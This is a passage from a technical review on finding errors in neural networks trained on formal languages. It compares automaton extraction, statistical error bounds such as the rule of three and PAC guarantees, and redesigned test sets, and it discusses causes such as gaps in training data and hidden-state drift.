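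On the remaining five languages, which included Tomita 5 and 6, the transformers did about as well as guessing. Zhang and colleagues report that the automata extracted for languages that transformers struggle with have around 30 states, while the targets typically have fewer than ten. They interpret the extra states as evidence that the transformers memorized sequences instead of learning the rule. But for these five languages, the imitations agreed with their transformers on only 50% to 78% of strings, so the extra states may come from the imitations.

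### Grammars and unbalanced strings

Methods that extract grammars instead of DFAs represent a balanced string as a tree. Each opening bracket is a node with two branches, one for what is inside the pair and one that starts with the matching closing bracket. An extension of L\* then learns which trees the network accepts.

Some trees don't fit this pattern, and reading off their symbols can give an unbalanced string such as `(()`. The earlier method rejects these trees without running the network. In November 2026, da Silva and Yovine removed that restriction by running the network on unbalanced strings too and including the results in the learned tree automaton. Their method finds counterexamples by sampling random trees, so it doesn't need access to hidden states and works on transformers.

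They tried both methods on a transformer that another researcher had trained on balanced parentheses. The earlier method stopped after 136 queries with exactly the correct grammar and missed all the errors that the new method found. The new method made 12,001 queries about unbalanced strings, and the transformer accepted 9,535 of them, including 4,464 with too many closing parentheses and 5,071 with too many opening ones.

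Da Silva and Yovine also ran the new method on 15 grammars that accept only well-matched strings. As expected, none of the 24,228 queries about ill-matched strings produced an acceptance, so the method raised no false alarms. The test doesn't measure how often networks are correct, because its targets were exact grammars rather than trained networks.

The 9,535 acceptances don't give an error rate for the transformer, because the learner chose its queries partly in response to earlier answers, and some strings may count more than once, since different trees can represent the same string. Da Silva and Yovine give no test accuracy for the transformer. A network that accepts so many unbalanced strings might well fail an ordinary test that included them.

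## What a clean test sample guarantees

Searches found errors in networks with perfect or nearly perfect test scores, but those scores are still informative. Under the right conditions, a test with no mistakes sets an upper limit on the network's error rate, but only for strings from the same source as the test.

### The rule of three

Suppose a network misclassifies a share $e$ of the strings from some source. A single random string then has a probability of $1-e$ of revealing no error, and $n$ independent strings all come out clean with probability $(1-e)^n$. The usual limit is the value of $e$ at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

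$$(1-e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 2,000 clean strings the limit is 0.15%, and with 1,000 it is 0.3%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the same formula, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

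The 95% means that if the network's true error rate were above 0.15%, fewer than one test in 20 of this size would come out clean. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.15%, which also depends on what one believed before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different "noninformative" starting assumptions can lead to conflicting advice when an event has not yet occurred. For 2,000 clean strings, treating all error rates as equally likely beforehand gives a 95% limit of 0.15%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about 0.1%.

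Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the general form of the limit, $\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of being misled. They also state that accuracy on test data provides no provable probabilistic guarantee. That is too strong, because the same calculation applies to any properly held-out test set. It is a fair description of many published scores, though, because the calculation has three conditions:

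- The test strings are independent random draws.
- Nobody used them to train the network, to decide when to stop training or to choose between networks.
- The strings that the network will meet in use come from the same distribution.

### Which published scores meet the conditions

The email network comes closest. Weiss and colleagues drew its 2,000 test strings, half valid and half invalid, from the generators that had produced the training data. Each half has its own error limit of 0.3%, so the network could wrongly accept up to three in every 1,000 invalid strings from that generator, as it does 25.net, and its perfect score would still not be surprising.

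Even here there is some doubt about selection. Weiss and colleagues may have trained several email networks and picked this one partly for its perfect score. If someone tests $k$ networks, the chance that any network with an error rate of $e$ or more comes out clean is at most $k(1-e)^n$. The limit then rises to

$$\frac{\ln(k/0.05)}{n},$$

which for 20 networks is about $6/n$, twice the usual limit.

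Most of the other perfect scores clearly involve selection. Muškardin and colleagues trained their Tomita networks until they were perfect on the validation strings. Mayr and colleagues trained a network on one kind of bracket until it was perfect on a "test set" of 50,000 strings. If those strings had played no part in training, they would have limited the error rate to 0.006%. The later check of this network is better evidence because it used fresh strings. The network wrongly accepted none of up to 240,000, which limits such errors to about one in 80,000 strings from the sampled distribution.

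The number-normalizing network of Gorman and Sproat, which Weiss and colleagues cite as a warning, shows how much these conditions matter. It made no errors on 2.2 million development examples. By the rule of three, its error rate should be below 0.00014%, so it should average at most 0.33 errors on a further 240,000 examples. The chance of two or more errors would be at most about 4%, yet the network made several. Probably the development set had influenced training, or the new examples came from a somewhat different distribution.

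### Why a perfect training score gives no limit

The formula $(1-e)^n$ applies only if the network was fixed before the strings were drawn. It does not apply to the training strings, because training adjusts the network until it classifies them correctly. A lookup table that stores every training string and guesses on all others is certain to score 100% on the training strings, even though it would score only about 50% on new ones.

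One could try to correct for this by treating training as a choice among all the networks it could have produced. The parentheses GRU has roughly 27,000 weights. If each is a 32-bit number, there are about $2^{870{,}000}$ possible networks. Putting that number into the formula for $k$ networks, with the GRU's 44,697 training strings, gives an upper limit of about 13.5 on the error rate. An error rate can never exceed 1, so this limit is uninformative. Learning theory has sharper bounds, but computing them requires information beyond the training score.

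This leaves the parentheses networks with only their scores on uniformly random strings. Weiss and colleagues used those scores to select networks, so the rule of three does not strictly apply to them either. Even if it did, random strings would be a poor test of whether a network can match parentheses.

### What random strings leave out

Consider uniformly random strings of 28 symbols over the 28-symbol alphabet, the longest that Weiss and colleagues used in that check. Each symbol is a parenthesis with probability 2/28, or 1/14, so the chance of exactly $j$ parentheses is

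$$\binom{28}{j}\left(\frac{1}{14}\right)^{j}\left(\frac{13}{14}\right)^{28-j}.$$

Each of the $j$ parentheses is equally likely to open or close, so all $2^j$ arrangements are equally likely. For $j = 4$, two of the 16 arrangements are balanced, `()()` and `(())`, and only the second is nested. An odd number of parentheses cannot balance.

| Parentheses | Share of strings | Balanced arrangements | Balanced strings | Balanced with nesting |
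|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.56% | 1 of 1 | 12.56% | none |
| 2 | 28.08% | 1 of 4 | 7.02% | none |
| 4 | 9.00% | 2 of 16 | 1.13% | 0.56% |
| 6 | 0.98% | 5 of 64 | 0.08% | 0.06% |
| 8 or more, even | 0.05% | varies | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Total | | | about 21% | about 0.6% |

More than half of the balanced strings contain no parentheses. A classifier that handled flat strings such as `a()b()` correctly but rejected all nesting would misclassify only 0.6% of these strings.

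A balanced string that nests to depth eight needs at least 16 parentheses. The chance that a random string has exactly 16 is about $5.7 \times 10^{-12}$, and only one of their $2^{16}$ arrangements is balanced and reaches depth eight, the one with all eight opening parentheses first. The combined probability is about $9 \times 10^{-17}$, and longer arrangements add only about 1% to that, so roughly one string in $10^{16}$ qualifies. At a million strings per second, finding one would take about 360 years on average.

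Refinement-based search found that the GRU misclassifies a string similarly unlikely to appear in a random sample. The string contains 17 parentheses, and only about one random 28-symbol string in three trillion has that many.

Weiss and colleagues used a somewhat stricter check than a single score at length 28. They required 99.9% accuracy over about 9,000 strings of ten different lengths. The classifier that rejects all nesting would make about 19 mistakes on such a set, scoring 99.8%, and would usually fail. But a classifier that handled two levels of nesting and rejected anything deeper would make only 0.34 mistakes on average and would get a perfect score about seven times in ten.

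Zuurmond (2024), in *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks*, had a similar problem with palindromes. A random string of 20 a's and b's has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being a palindrome, and one of 50 symbols has a chance of about 1 in 34 million. L\* stopped after 96 equivalence queries because random sampling found no further counterexample, and the resulting automaton was accurate only up to a certain length. When Zuurmond lowered the error tolerance from 1% to 0.01%, the extraction no longer finished within five minutes.

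### The guarantee behind random sampling

The tolerance in Zuurmond's experiment comes from a version of the same calculation for L\*, which tests a series of hypotheses instead of one fixed network. Angluin showed in 1988 how random tests can replace exact equivalence queries. The user chooses an error tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. If hypothesis number $t$ passes

$$q_t = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + t\ln 2\right)$$

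random tests, rounded up, L\* accepts it.

The number of tests grows with $t$ because every new hypothesis is another opportunity to accept a bad one. A hypothesis that disagrees with the network on at least a share $\varepsilon$ of strings passes all its tests with probability at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{q_t} \le \exp(-\varepsilon q_t) \le \frac{\delta}{2^t}.$$

The failure probabilities allowed for successive hypotheses, $\delta/2$, $\delta/4$, $\delta/8$ and so on, add up to at most $\delta$, however many hypotheses L\* proposes. Muškardin and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.001 and $\delta$ to 0.01, so the first hypothesis has to pass about 5,300 tests, and each later one about 690 more than the one before.

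Computer scientists call the result "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" means the hypothesis disagrees with the network on less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of strings from the sampled distribution. "Probably" means the procedure accepts a hypothesis that fails this standard in at most a fraction $\delta$ of runs. The guarantee does not apply if the extraction runs out of time before L\* accepts a hypothesis.

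The guarantee limits how often the hypothesis disagrees with the network. It limits the network's own error rate only if the accepted hypothesis is the target automaton. In that case, the last round was a clean test of the network, and testing the network directly on the same strings would have given the same information.

An extraction can satisfy this guarantee and still miss known errors. Zuurmond trained an LSTM on the counting language, in which strings must contain the digits 1 to 5 in order. The LSTM misclassified 38 of 8,928 test strings, or 0.43%. Zuurmond then ran L\* on it with a tolerance of 1% and a failure probability of 5%. The first automaton that passed was wrong about what happens after an out-of-order digit. This affected only 24 of the test strings, well within the tolerance.

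Zuurmond repeated the extraction 200 times. In 119 runs it produced exactly the target automaton, so those runs missed all of the network's errors. Only five runs found any of the errors, and eight found any when the failure probability was 1%.

An error rate also depends heavily on the distribution of strings. If the network had erred on 0.43% of the strings sampled during extraction, even the smallest round, of 369 tests, would have exposed an error 79% of the time. The rate on those strings must have been much lower. A likely reason is that 35 of the 38 misclassified test strings were valid, and valid strings made up half of the test set but were probably much rarer in the samples that L\* used.

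### Does the guarantee give a false sense of security?

Muškardin and colleagues argue that such guarantees can create a "false sense of security". Their evidence comes from the parentheses network whose automaton had passed random sampling with a tolerance of 0.001. If the automaton met that tolerance, random sampling would need more than 1,000 further tests on average to find a counterexample. Model-guided testing found one within 354 tests in every run, and some runs took fewer than ten.

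The two results need not conflict. The guarantee covered uniformly random strings of 4 to 20 symbols, whereas the guided tests came from a different distribution, designed to explore the automaton's states. Finding many errors under one distribution does not show that they are common under another.

The published counterexamples suggest that the accepted automaton was correct up to nesting depth 2 and rejected anything deeper. If so, it was wrong only on balanced strings with three or more levels, which make up about six in a million of the sampled strings. That error rate is well within the tolerance of one in 1,000, and a round of about 6,700 random tests would have missed the fault 96% of the time. The guarantee was almost certainly true, even though the automaton failed at three nested pairs.

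Muškardin and colleagues accept that the guarantee is relative to the sampled distribution, but they question its practical value when that distribution does not match how people will use the network. They are right about the published experiments. Researchers choose uniform sampling because it is simple, but for the parentheses task it produces strings in which, on average, 26 of every 28 symbols are letters, and nobody needs a parentheses checker for such strings. It is also easy to quote a number such as "99.9% agreement" without the distribution it depends on.

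Muškardin and colleagues note that model-guided testing does not directly provide such a guarantee, because its distribution changes with every hypothesis. Even when it stops finding counterexamples, the result does not establish a maximum error rate. A developer who knows what strings to expect can sample from those and get a meaningful limit. Without that knowledge, guided testing is more likely to reveal a fault, which is why Muškardin and colleagues prefer it in that situation.

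### How often a network errs, and whether it errs at all

Much of this dispute comes from confusing a low error rate with the absence of errors. A clean sample puts a bound on how often the network errs on a given distribution, but it can't show that the network never errs. *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, 2019) makes this point about perfect accuracy on a set of any size.

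A misclassified string proves that the network makes errors but gives almost no information about how often. The string 25.net proves only that the email network's error rate on uniformly random six-symbol strings is at least one in three billion, the chance of drawing that exact string. Even an infinite family of errors can be rare. Khmelnitsky and colleagues built one over a five-letter alphabet by repeating `abce`. A random string of the right length has a one in 3,125 chance of matching the family's shortest member and about a one in two million chance of matching the next.

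How much a clean sample should raise confidence that a network has no errors depends on how rare the errors might be. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the network is perfect or that it gets one string in 34,000 wrong, the rough estimate for the Tomita 3 network. After 2,000 clean strings, the probability that it is perfect rises only from 50% to 51%. If the alternative were instead an error rate of 1%, the same sample would almost rule it out.

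Exhaustive testing can settle whether a network errs on strings up to a given length. Zuurmond's network for repetitions of `ab`, which is Tomita 2 with different symbols, accepted all 26 strings of up to 50 symbols that belong to the language, so it makes no wrong rejections in that range. The test included only 38 strings from outside the language, so the network could still wrongly accept up to 7.6% of such strings. A two-symbol alphabet has about 2.1 million strings of up to 20 symbols, few enough to test them all, but the email alphabet has more than that at length five alone.

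When inputs come from a stable source and each mistake does little harm, the error rate is more useful than knowing whether the network errs at all. If the email network checked a million strings like those in its test set, the limit of 0.15% would allow up to 1,500 mistakes, which might be acceptable for a web form. Whether the network errs at all matters more when a single failure would be serious, or when someone claims that the network has learned the rule. Rare errors can also matter when a network checks many strings, since one error in 34,000 strings means about 29 in a million.

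A low error rate on ordinary strings gives little protection against an attacker who can search systematically for mistakes. Mayr and colleagues list intrusion detection and malware detection among the uses of recurrent networks, and attackers in both fields have a reason to search. A low error rate $e$ does protect against random guessing, which would take $1/e$ tries on average. But refinement-based search found 25.net within seconds, and an attacker who can't see the network's hidden states could use model-guided testing instead. An attacker who finds one string that works can submit it every time, making the network's error rate on that attacker's inputs 100%.

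## Do better-designed test sets find the same errors?

A test that finds no errors limits the error rate only for strings like those in the test, so researchers have also tried longer strings, strings close to the boundary of the language, and stricter scores. These tests require a way to label the new strings, but they don't require learning an automaton.

### An early case: Russian number names

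In *Minimally Supervised Number Normalization* (2016), Gorman and Sproat trained an LSTM-based network to write out numbers in Russian so that a speech synthesizer could read them aloud. The right words depend on grammatical case and gender as well as the number. The network was perfect on 2.2 million development examples but made a few errors on new ones. For example, it turned 9801 into the words for 9701, with every grammatical ending correct.

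Gorman and Sproat considered the network unusable for speech, because listeners can overlook a wrong ending but a wrong number misleads them. A small test would probably have missed the problem, because a network that makes one error in 10,000 examples has about a 90% chance of a perfect score on a test of 1,000. A second network in the same paper scored 100% on a test of that size, so it could have been making errors just as often.

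The inputs were numbers up to a million, apparently combined with six cases and four gender or plural markings. That makes about 24 million possible inputs, few enough to run the network on all of them. However, a test counts a correct answer as an error wherever the label is wrong. The labels came from an existing text-to-speech system, and the study found several long-standing bugs in hand-written number grammars.

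In *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization*, Sproat and Jaitly (2016) reported a similar result with general text. Some of their networks had very good overall accuracy but still made problematic errors.

### Longer strings

In *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2025) trained recurrent networks on 27 languages of infinite sequences. Engineers use such languages to specify systems that run indefinitely, such as lifts and traffic lights. Each training string describes an infinite sequence by giving its beginning, a separator and a block that repeats forever, so the network reads a finite string. The target automata had 3 to 105 states. Training strings had 2 to 64 symbols, and the test used 512 strings of each length from 2 to 512.

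Average accuracy within the training lengths was 100.0%. On longer strings, 25 of the 27 networks stayed above 98%. The other two averaged 81.5% and 76.8% because their accuracy dropped abruptly past a certain length. One was perfect up to length 344, then fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The other started to fail at length 300.

By length 344, the first network had classified about 175,000 test strings without a mistake. The 3/n rule would put its error rate on such strings below about 0.002%, but that limit doesn't apply to strings of 345 symbols.

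Pert and colleagues also measured accuracy on 512-symbol strings during training. One of the two networks reached 100% early on and later dropped to 50%, while the other went back and forth between 100% and 50%. They trained only one network per language, so these failures may be due to the languages or to unlucky training runs.

A year later, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, compared several architectures on 21 regular tasks, with three training runs for each. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on 512 strings of every length from 41 to 500. Their own model combines neighboring symbols in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one vector represents the whole string. These are some of the average accuracies:

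| Task | Simple recurrent network | LSTM | Transformer (one version) | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 3, 4 and 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tomita 5 | 100% | 100% | 74.3% | 100% |
| Tomita 6 | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Parentheses nested up to depth 8 | 99.2% | 89.0% | 89.7% | 98.1% |
| Parentheses nested up to depth 12 | 92.7% | 82.1% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| Remember the first of two possible symbols | 82.2% | 100% | 56.0% | 100% |

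The perfect Tomita scores are too imprecise to contradict the errors that model-guided testing found in other Tomita networks. Each network classified about 235,000 test strings, so it could make more than 100 mistakes and still have a score that rounds to 100.0%. A network that erred on one string in 34,000, the rough estimate for the Tomita 3 network of Muškardin and colleagues, would make only about seven. The tests also left out strings of 40 symbols or fewer, so the scores don't account for errors on those strings.

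Whether a transformer handles longer strings can depend on small details of the language. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) compared two languages, one with strings built from the blocks `ab` and `aabb`, the other with strings built from `ab` and `bbaa`. After training on strings of up to 50 symbols, transformers did much better on longer strings in one language than in the other. The paper gives an algorithm for predicting which regular languages transformers will handle at greater lengths. Testers can use it to predict where failures are likely, but not to certify an individual network, because training may still go wrong.

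### Strings one edit from the boundary

A network may do well on random strings by relying on features that most valid strings share. Two strings that differ by one symbol share nearly all of these features, so if only one is valid, the network needs something closer to the actual rule to tell them apart.

van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *MLRegTest*, built a benchmark on this idea, with 1,800 regular languages over alphabets of 4, 16 or 64 symbols. They trained four kinds of network on each language, using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 strings of 20 to 29 symbols. This gave 21,600 trained networks, and each took four tests. Two used random strings, either of the training lengths or of 31 to 50 symbols. The other two, which the paper calls adversarial, used similar lengths but paired each valid string with an invalid one that was one edit away. An edit adds, removes or replaces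 one symbol.

| Network | Random, short | Random, long | One edit apart, short | One edit apart, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 94.8% | 85.0% | 71.4% | 66.2% |
| GRU | 97.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| LSTM | 94.7% | 91.1% | 74.8% | 71.3% |
| Transformer | 96.1% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 69.0% |
| All | 94.4% | 88.8% | 78.1% | 73.4% |

(The bottom row seems to weight the languages differently from the others, which would explain why its first figure is lower than all four above it.)

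Average accuracy was about five percentage points lower on longer strings and about 15 points lower on near-boundary strings. A network that gives both strings in a pair the same answer gets exactly one of them wrong, so if networks rarely got both wrong, an accuracy of 78.1% means they failed to separate about 44% of the pairs.

Van der Poel and colleagues conclude that good scores on random strings can mislead researchers into thinking a network has generalized correctly, and they credit Weiss and colleagues with an earlier version of this observation. The averages support the warning, but they don't show how often a network with a perfect score still has errors. Most of the random-test averages were well below 100%, so many of these networks made mistakes even on random strings. The individual scores are public, so someone could count how many networks were perfect on random strings and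 failed on the pairs.

Near-boundary testing helps much less with some languages. In languages that depend on counting, such as strings with an even number of a's, longer strings lowered accuracy more than near-boundary ones did, probably because every string in such a language is near the boundary. Adding or removing one a changes the answer. In Tomita 5 and 6, too, every string outside the language is one edit from a string inside it, so a near-boundary test would be almost the same as a random one. Yet model-guided testing extracted automata with thousands of states from networks trained on these two languages.

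Tomita 1, which contains only strings of 1s, is the opposite case. The invalid strings one edit from the language are those with a single 0, and only 210 of them have 20 or fewer symbols. A test with all 210 would certainly expose a network that wrongly accepts 1110, while a random sample of all strings up to that length could easily miss the error.

The email network had already passed something close to a near-boundary test, because many of its invalid test strings were made by altering valid addresses. The string 25.net is also close to a valid address, since adding an @ gives 2@5.net, which is valid if addresses may start with a digit. But the generated addresses had at least nine symbols, so altering one could produce 25.net only by removing at least three symbols and leaving exactly the right six.

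MLRegTest would also miss errors on such short strings. Van der Poel and colleagues started at 20 symbols because some of their languages have very few valid or very few invalid strings at shorter lengths.

### A score based on 25 strings

A test score can also mislead because it covers too few strings. McCoy and Griffiths trained an LSTM on many formal languages so that it could learn new ones from a few examples. For each new language, they scored the LSTM on whether it produced the 25 most frequent strings and whether the strings it produced most often were valid.

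*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Tarshish et al., 2026) tested one of the published networks on strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's. For every $n$ up to 1,000, it checked whether the network predicted the end of the string at the right point.

| Training strings | Largest $n$ in training | Score on the 25 most frequent strings | Largest $n$ with the end predicted correctly |
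|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

Three of the five networks had a perfect score, but none got the end right beyond $n = 51$, and the network that counted furthest had the lowest score.

The 25-string score covers nearly all the strings the network would receive in practice. In this data, the probability that a string has more than $n$ a's is $(2/3)^n$. Only about one string in 25,000 has more than 25 a's, and about one in five million has more than 38. The network trained on 1,000 strings would therefore almost never make this mistake on strings from the same source as its training data, even though it hasn't learned to count.

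Automaton extraction might not have found the mistake. When Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from a different LSTM trained on this language, they ran out of time at $n = 20$. Testing one string for each value of $n$ takes much less computation, but it requires knowing beforehand that $n$ is what matters.

### More questions of the same kind

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) re-tests a transformer that Lake and Baroni published in 2023 and described as "perfectly systematic". The transformer is given a few made-up words, with their meanings shown as rows of colored discs, and must produce the meaning of a new phrase. Some words name colors, and others are instructions, such as to repeat a color three times.

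Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the original examples and used Lake and Baroni's own code to generate 100 new phrases. They tried each phrase with every assignment of words to colors. The model was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. One phrase it struggled with differed by a single word from one it had handled correctly in the original evaluation.

These errors were so common that finding them took no special search. The original evaluation missed them because it used only a handful of complex phrases. The 3/n bound depends on independent draws, and repeating a phrase with different made-up words adds test runs but no independent phrases.

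The model also failed outside its training range. It had learned instructions that produced two to eight discs, but it could not learn to repeat a color once or nine times.

### Consistency in current language models

A recurrent acceptor always gives the same answer to the same string, but a large language model may not, because it usually generates words partly at random. Testing a language model only once on a string can therefore miss an intermittent failure.

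*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

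Part of this drop comes from requiring several answers in a row to be right. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. The drop therefore doesn't show that the variants were harder, though the consistent score is useful to someone who needs a system to work every time.

The scores don't measure how often models fail on ordinary easy questions either, because Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models had gotten wrong at least once in four tries. The benchmark is therefore partly a search for errors, although it uses the failures of several models instead of an automaton learned from one model.

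### What query search adds

All of these test sets need a reference that can label every string, and a near-boundary test also needs a way to find the pairs. Van der Poel and colleagues used target automata for this. Pert and colleagues also generated their infinite-sequence data from automata, but left out targets with more than 200 states because generating strings became too slow.

Query search needs far fewer labels, because it needs a reference only to check the counterexamples. For the counting network of Weiss and colleagues, a person could check all 14 strings by hand. But the search must run the network many times and may reach its time limit before it finds anything. The refinement-based version also needs access to the hidden states.

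A test set can be reused on any number of networks, but it only finds errors on the kinds of strings its designer thought to include. The table compares the methods on five known failures. Entries for tests that nobody ran are inferred from the strings involved.

| Known failure | Longer strings | Near-boundary strings | Query search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email LSTM accepts 25.net | would miss it, because the string is too short | could find it if the test included very short strings | found it in seconds |
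| Parentheses GRU accepts an unbalanced string nine levels deep | would miss it, because the string is within the training lengths | unlikely to find it unless the test favored deep nesting | found it in about 11 seconds |
| Tomita 3 network's first error | unclear, because the string is unpublished | unclear | found it after 1,428 guided tests |
| Infinite-sequence network fails from length 345 | found it | could find it only with strings that long | would miss it with tests of 4 to 20 symbols |
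| LSTM stops counting correctly after $n = 38$ | found it | could find it only with strings that long | might run out of time first |

None of the studies that redesigned a test set also ran a query search on the same networks. Both papers by Pert and colleagues leave extraction to future work.

A few extraction studies come close to comparing test sets with query searches directly. For the transformers trained on odd numbers of 1s in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers*, and for Zuurmond's counting LSTM, ordinary tests exposed errors that most of the query searches missed. For the email network, the query search exposed errors that the tests missed. The only searches that missed errors found by the test sets were ones that stopped early or sampled at random.

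MLRegTest would suit a direct comparison with model-guided testing. Its creators built an automaton for each of the 1,800 languages, so a program could check exactly whether an extracted automaton matches the target. The code for the experiments is public, so researchers could retrain the networks, pick those with perfect scores on all four tests, and run the model-guided search on them.

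## Where the errors come from: training data and hidden states

Two explanations fit most of the known errors. The training data may have left out some kind of invalid string, so training never corrected the network's answers on such strings. Or the network's state vector may shift slightly with each symbol until, on a long string, it crosses the boundary between accepting and rejecting.

### Gaps in the training data

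Valid email addresses share one structure, but a string can be invalid in countless ways, and a training set can include only some of them. Weiss and colleagues used altered addresses and random sequences as invalid examples. These would seldom include a string like 25.net, because an altered address usually keeps its @ and most of its length, and a random sequence almost never ends in .net.

The choice of endings may have widened the gap, but the description doesn't make clear how the generator picked them. If it was equally likely to pick any of the 678 endings (.com, .net and 676 of the form .co.xy), only about 30 of the 20,000 valid training addresses ended in .net. The network would then have had very few examples, valid or altered, from which to learn that ending in .net doesn't by itself make a string a valid address. If the generator instead chose first among the three kinds of ending,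 about 6,700 addresses ended in .net and the gap was much smaller.

The errors are also the kind that this explanation predicts. The 2018 paper identifies 17 errors across the email, counting, JSON and parentheses networks, and in all 17 a network accepts an invalid string. However, the search favors such errors because it returns the shortest counterexample available, and most short strings in these languages are invalid.

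The counting network gives more specific evidence. Its five errors are all strings of three or four letters followed by 11. Such strings are invalid whatever their letters, because a valid string needs all five digits, yet the network accepts `blw11` and rejects `bzm11`. If Weiss and colleagues made this network's invalid strings by altering valid ones, they would have had to remove or replace at least four digits to produce strings like these. Training may therefore have done little to determine the network's answers on them, which would let irrelevant letters affect the result.

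Wang and colleagues ran what amounts to a cleaner test, although for a different purpose. They trained networks on the Tomita languages without any strings shorter than three symbols. The automata they extracted recognized valid strings correctly except those shorter than that. These exceptions required extra states. The automata for Tomita 3, 4 and 7 had 6, 5 and 7 states, while the target automata had 5, 4 and 5. The networks that Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained on Tomita 2 without the empty string apparently made the same kind of error.

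Complete data on short strings would not rule out errors on longer ones. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, notes that any two different minimal DFAs with $k$ states disagree on some string of at most $2k-1$ symbols. For Tomita 1, $k$ is 2, so the strings of up to three symbols are enough to identify the right two-state DFA. But a network can behave like a much larger automaton. For example, a network that wrongly accepts 1110 but otherwise follows the rule classifies every string of up to three symbols correctly.

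Marzouk also describes a way to fill gaps deliberately. The method finds several strings that lead to each state of the target automaton, then adds random endings to them. The endings are balanced so that any two states get different labels about half the time. This gives the network examples that separate every pair of states, but the method requires knowing the target automaton.

### What would test this explanation

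Weiss and colleagues write that the parentheses GRU "overfit to random peculiarities in the training data", but one network isn't enough to establish that. Comparing it with their LSTM, in which the search found no error, doesn't help much, because the two networks differed in design and had separately generated training sets.

One test would be to train many GRUs of the same design, each on a fresh sample from the same generator. If quirks of the original training sample caused the error, the new networks should make different errors. If most of the networks accepted the same unbalanced string, the cause would more likely be the generator or the GRU design.

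A second test would be to retrain a network on the strings it misclassified and repeat the search. For the email network, the new training data should include 25.net and many other addresses without an @, with some similar strings held out for testing. If the retrained network also rejects the held-out strings, and the search finds no more errors of that kind, a gap in the original training data is a good explanation. If it rejects only the strings added to training, it has probably memorized them. Weiss and colleagues do not report retraining any of their networks on the strings they found.

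### How a small drift becomes an error

A network can imitate a DFA only while its state vector stays in a region where the network behaves as the DFA would from the correct state. Consider a network for Tomita 1, the language of strings that contain only 1s, whose state is a single number $h$. It starts at $h = 1$ and accepts whenever $h$ is positive. Reading a 0 sets $h$ to −1. Reading a 1 should leave $h$ unchanged, but a small fault adds 0.003 to it.

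| Number of 1s after a 0 | $h$ | Network | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.000 | rejects | rejects |
| 63 | −0.811 | rejects | rejects |
| 333 | −0.001 | rejects | rejects |
| 334 | 0.002 | accepts | rejects |

If the training strings have at most 64 symbols, the network classifies all of them correctly. Even the output closest to the decision boundary at zero is far from it, so training does little to correct the fault.

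A network can avoid this problem if its update corrects small deviations. Suppose that when the network reads a 1, it first moves $h$ halfway toward −1 and then adds 0.003. After a 0, $h$ never rises above −0.994, however long the string is. But the same update would pull down the starting value of 1, so the network would wrongly reject the string 11. More generally, Marzouk points out that if an update brings all vectors closer together, the network eventually loses the distinction between any two states.

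The update therefore has to pull nearby vectors together while keeping different states apart. The function $\tanh(2h)$ does this for a single number. Applying it repeatedly moves any positive value toward about 0.96 and any negative value toward about −0.96. *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (Dave, Giles and colleagues, 2024) cites a related result by Omlin and Giles, who showed that provably stable second-order networks should keep their values close to the upper or lower limit.

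Pert and colleagues found that two networks fail abruptly on long strings, which looks like drift. Both target automata have an accepting state that they can never leave, so each network has to retain the information that this state was reached for the rest of the string. Pert and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause but say it needs further investigation. They don't report how many of the 25 successful targets also have such a state.

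### Do the hidden states form clusters?

If networks keep their vectors in the right regions, vectors that correspond to the same DFA state should group together. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues tested this on 1,350 networks trained on 59 regular languages (*On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, 2023). They collected about 10,000 state vectors from each network and labeled each vector with the state that the target automaton reached after reading the same symbols.

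Two standard methods that use flat boundaries, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, separated the labeled vectors perfectly in 91% and 74% of the networks, respectively. K-means then grouped the vectors without their labels. With eight clusters for every state in the target automaton, no cluster mixed vectors from different states in 58% of the networks.

K-means generally needed at least four clusters per state to work well, which suggests that networks often use several regions for one DFA state. The clusters also mixed states less as accuracy rose during training. In the three runs that Muškardin and colleagues plotted, the correlation between accuracy and this mixing was between −0.87 and −0.96.

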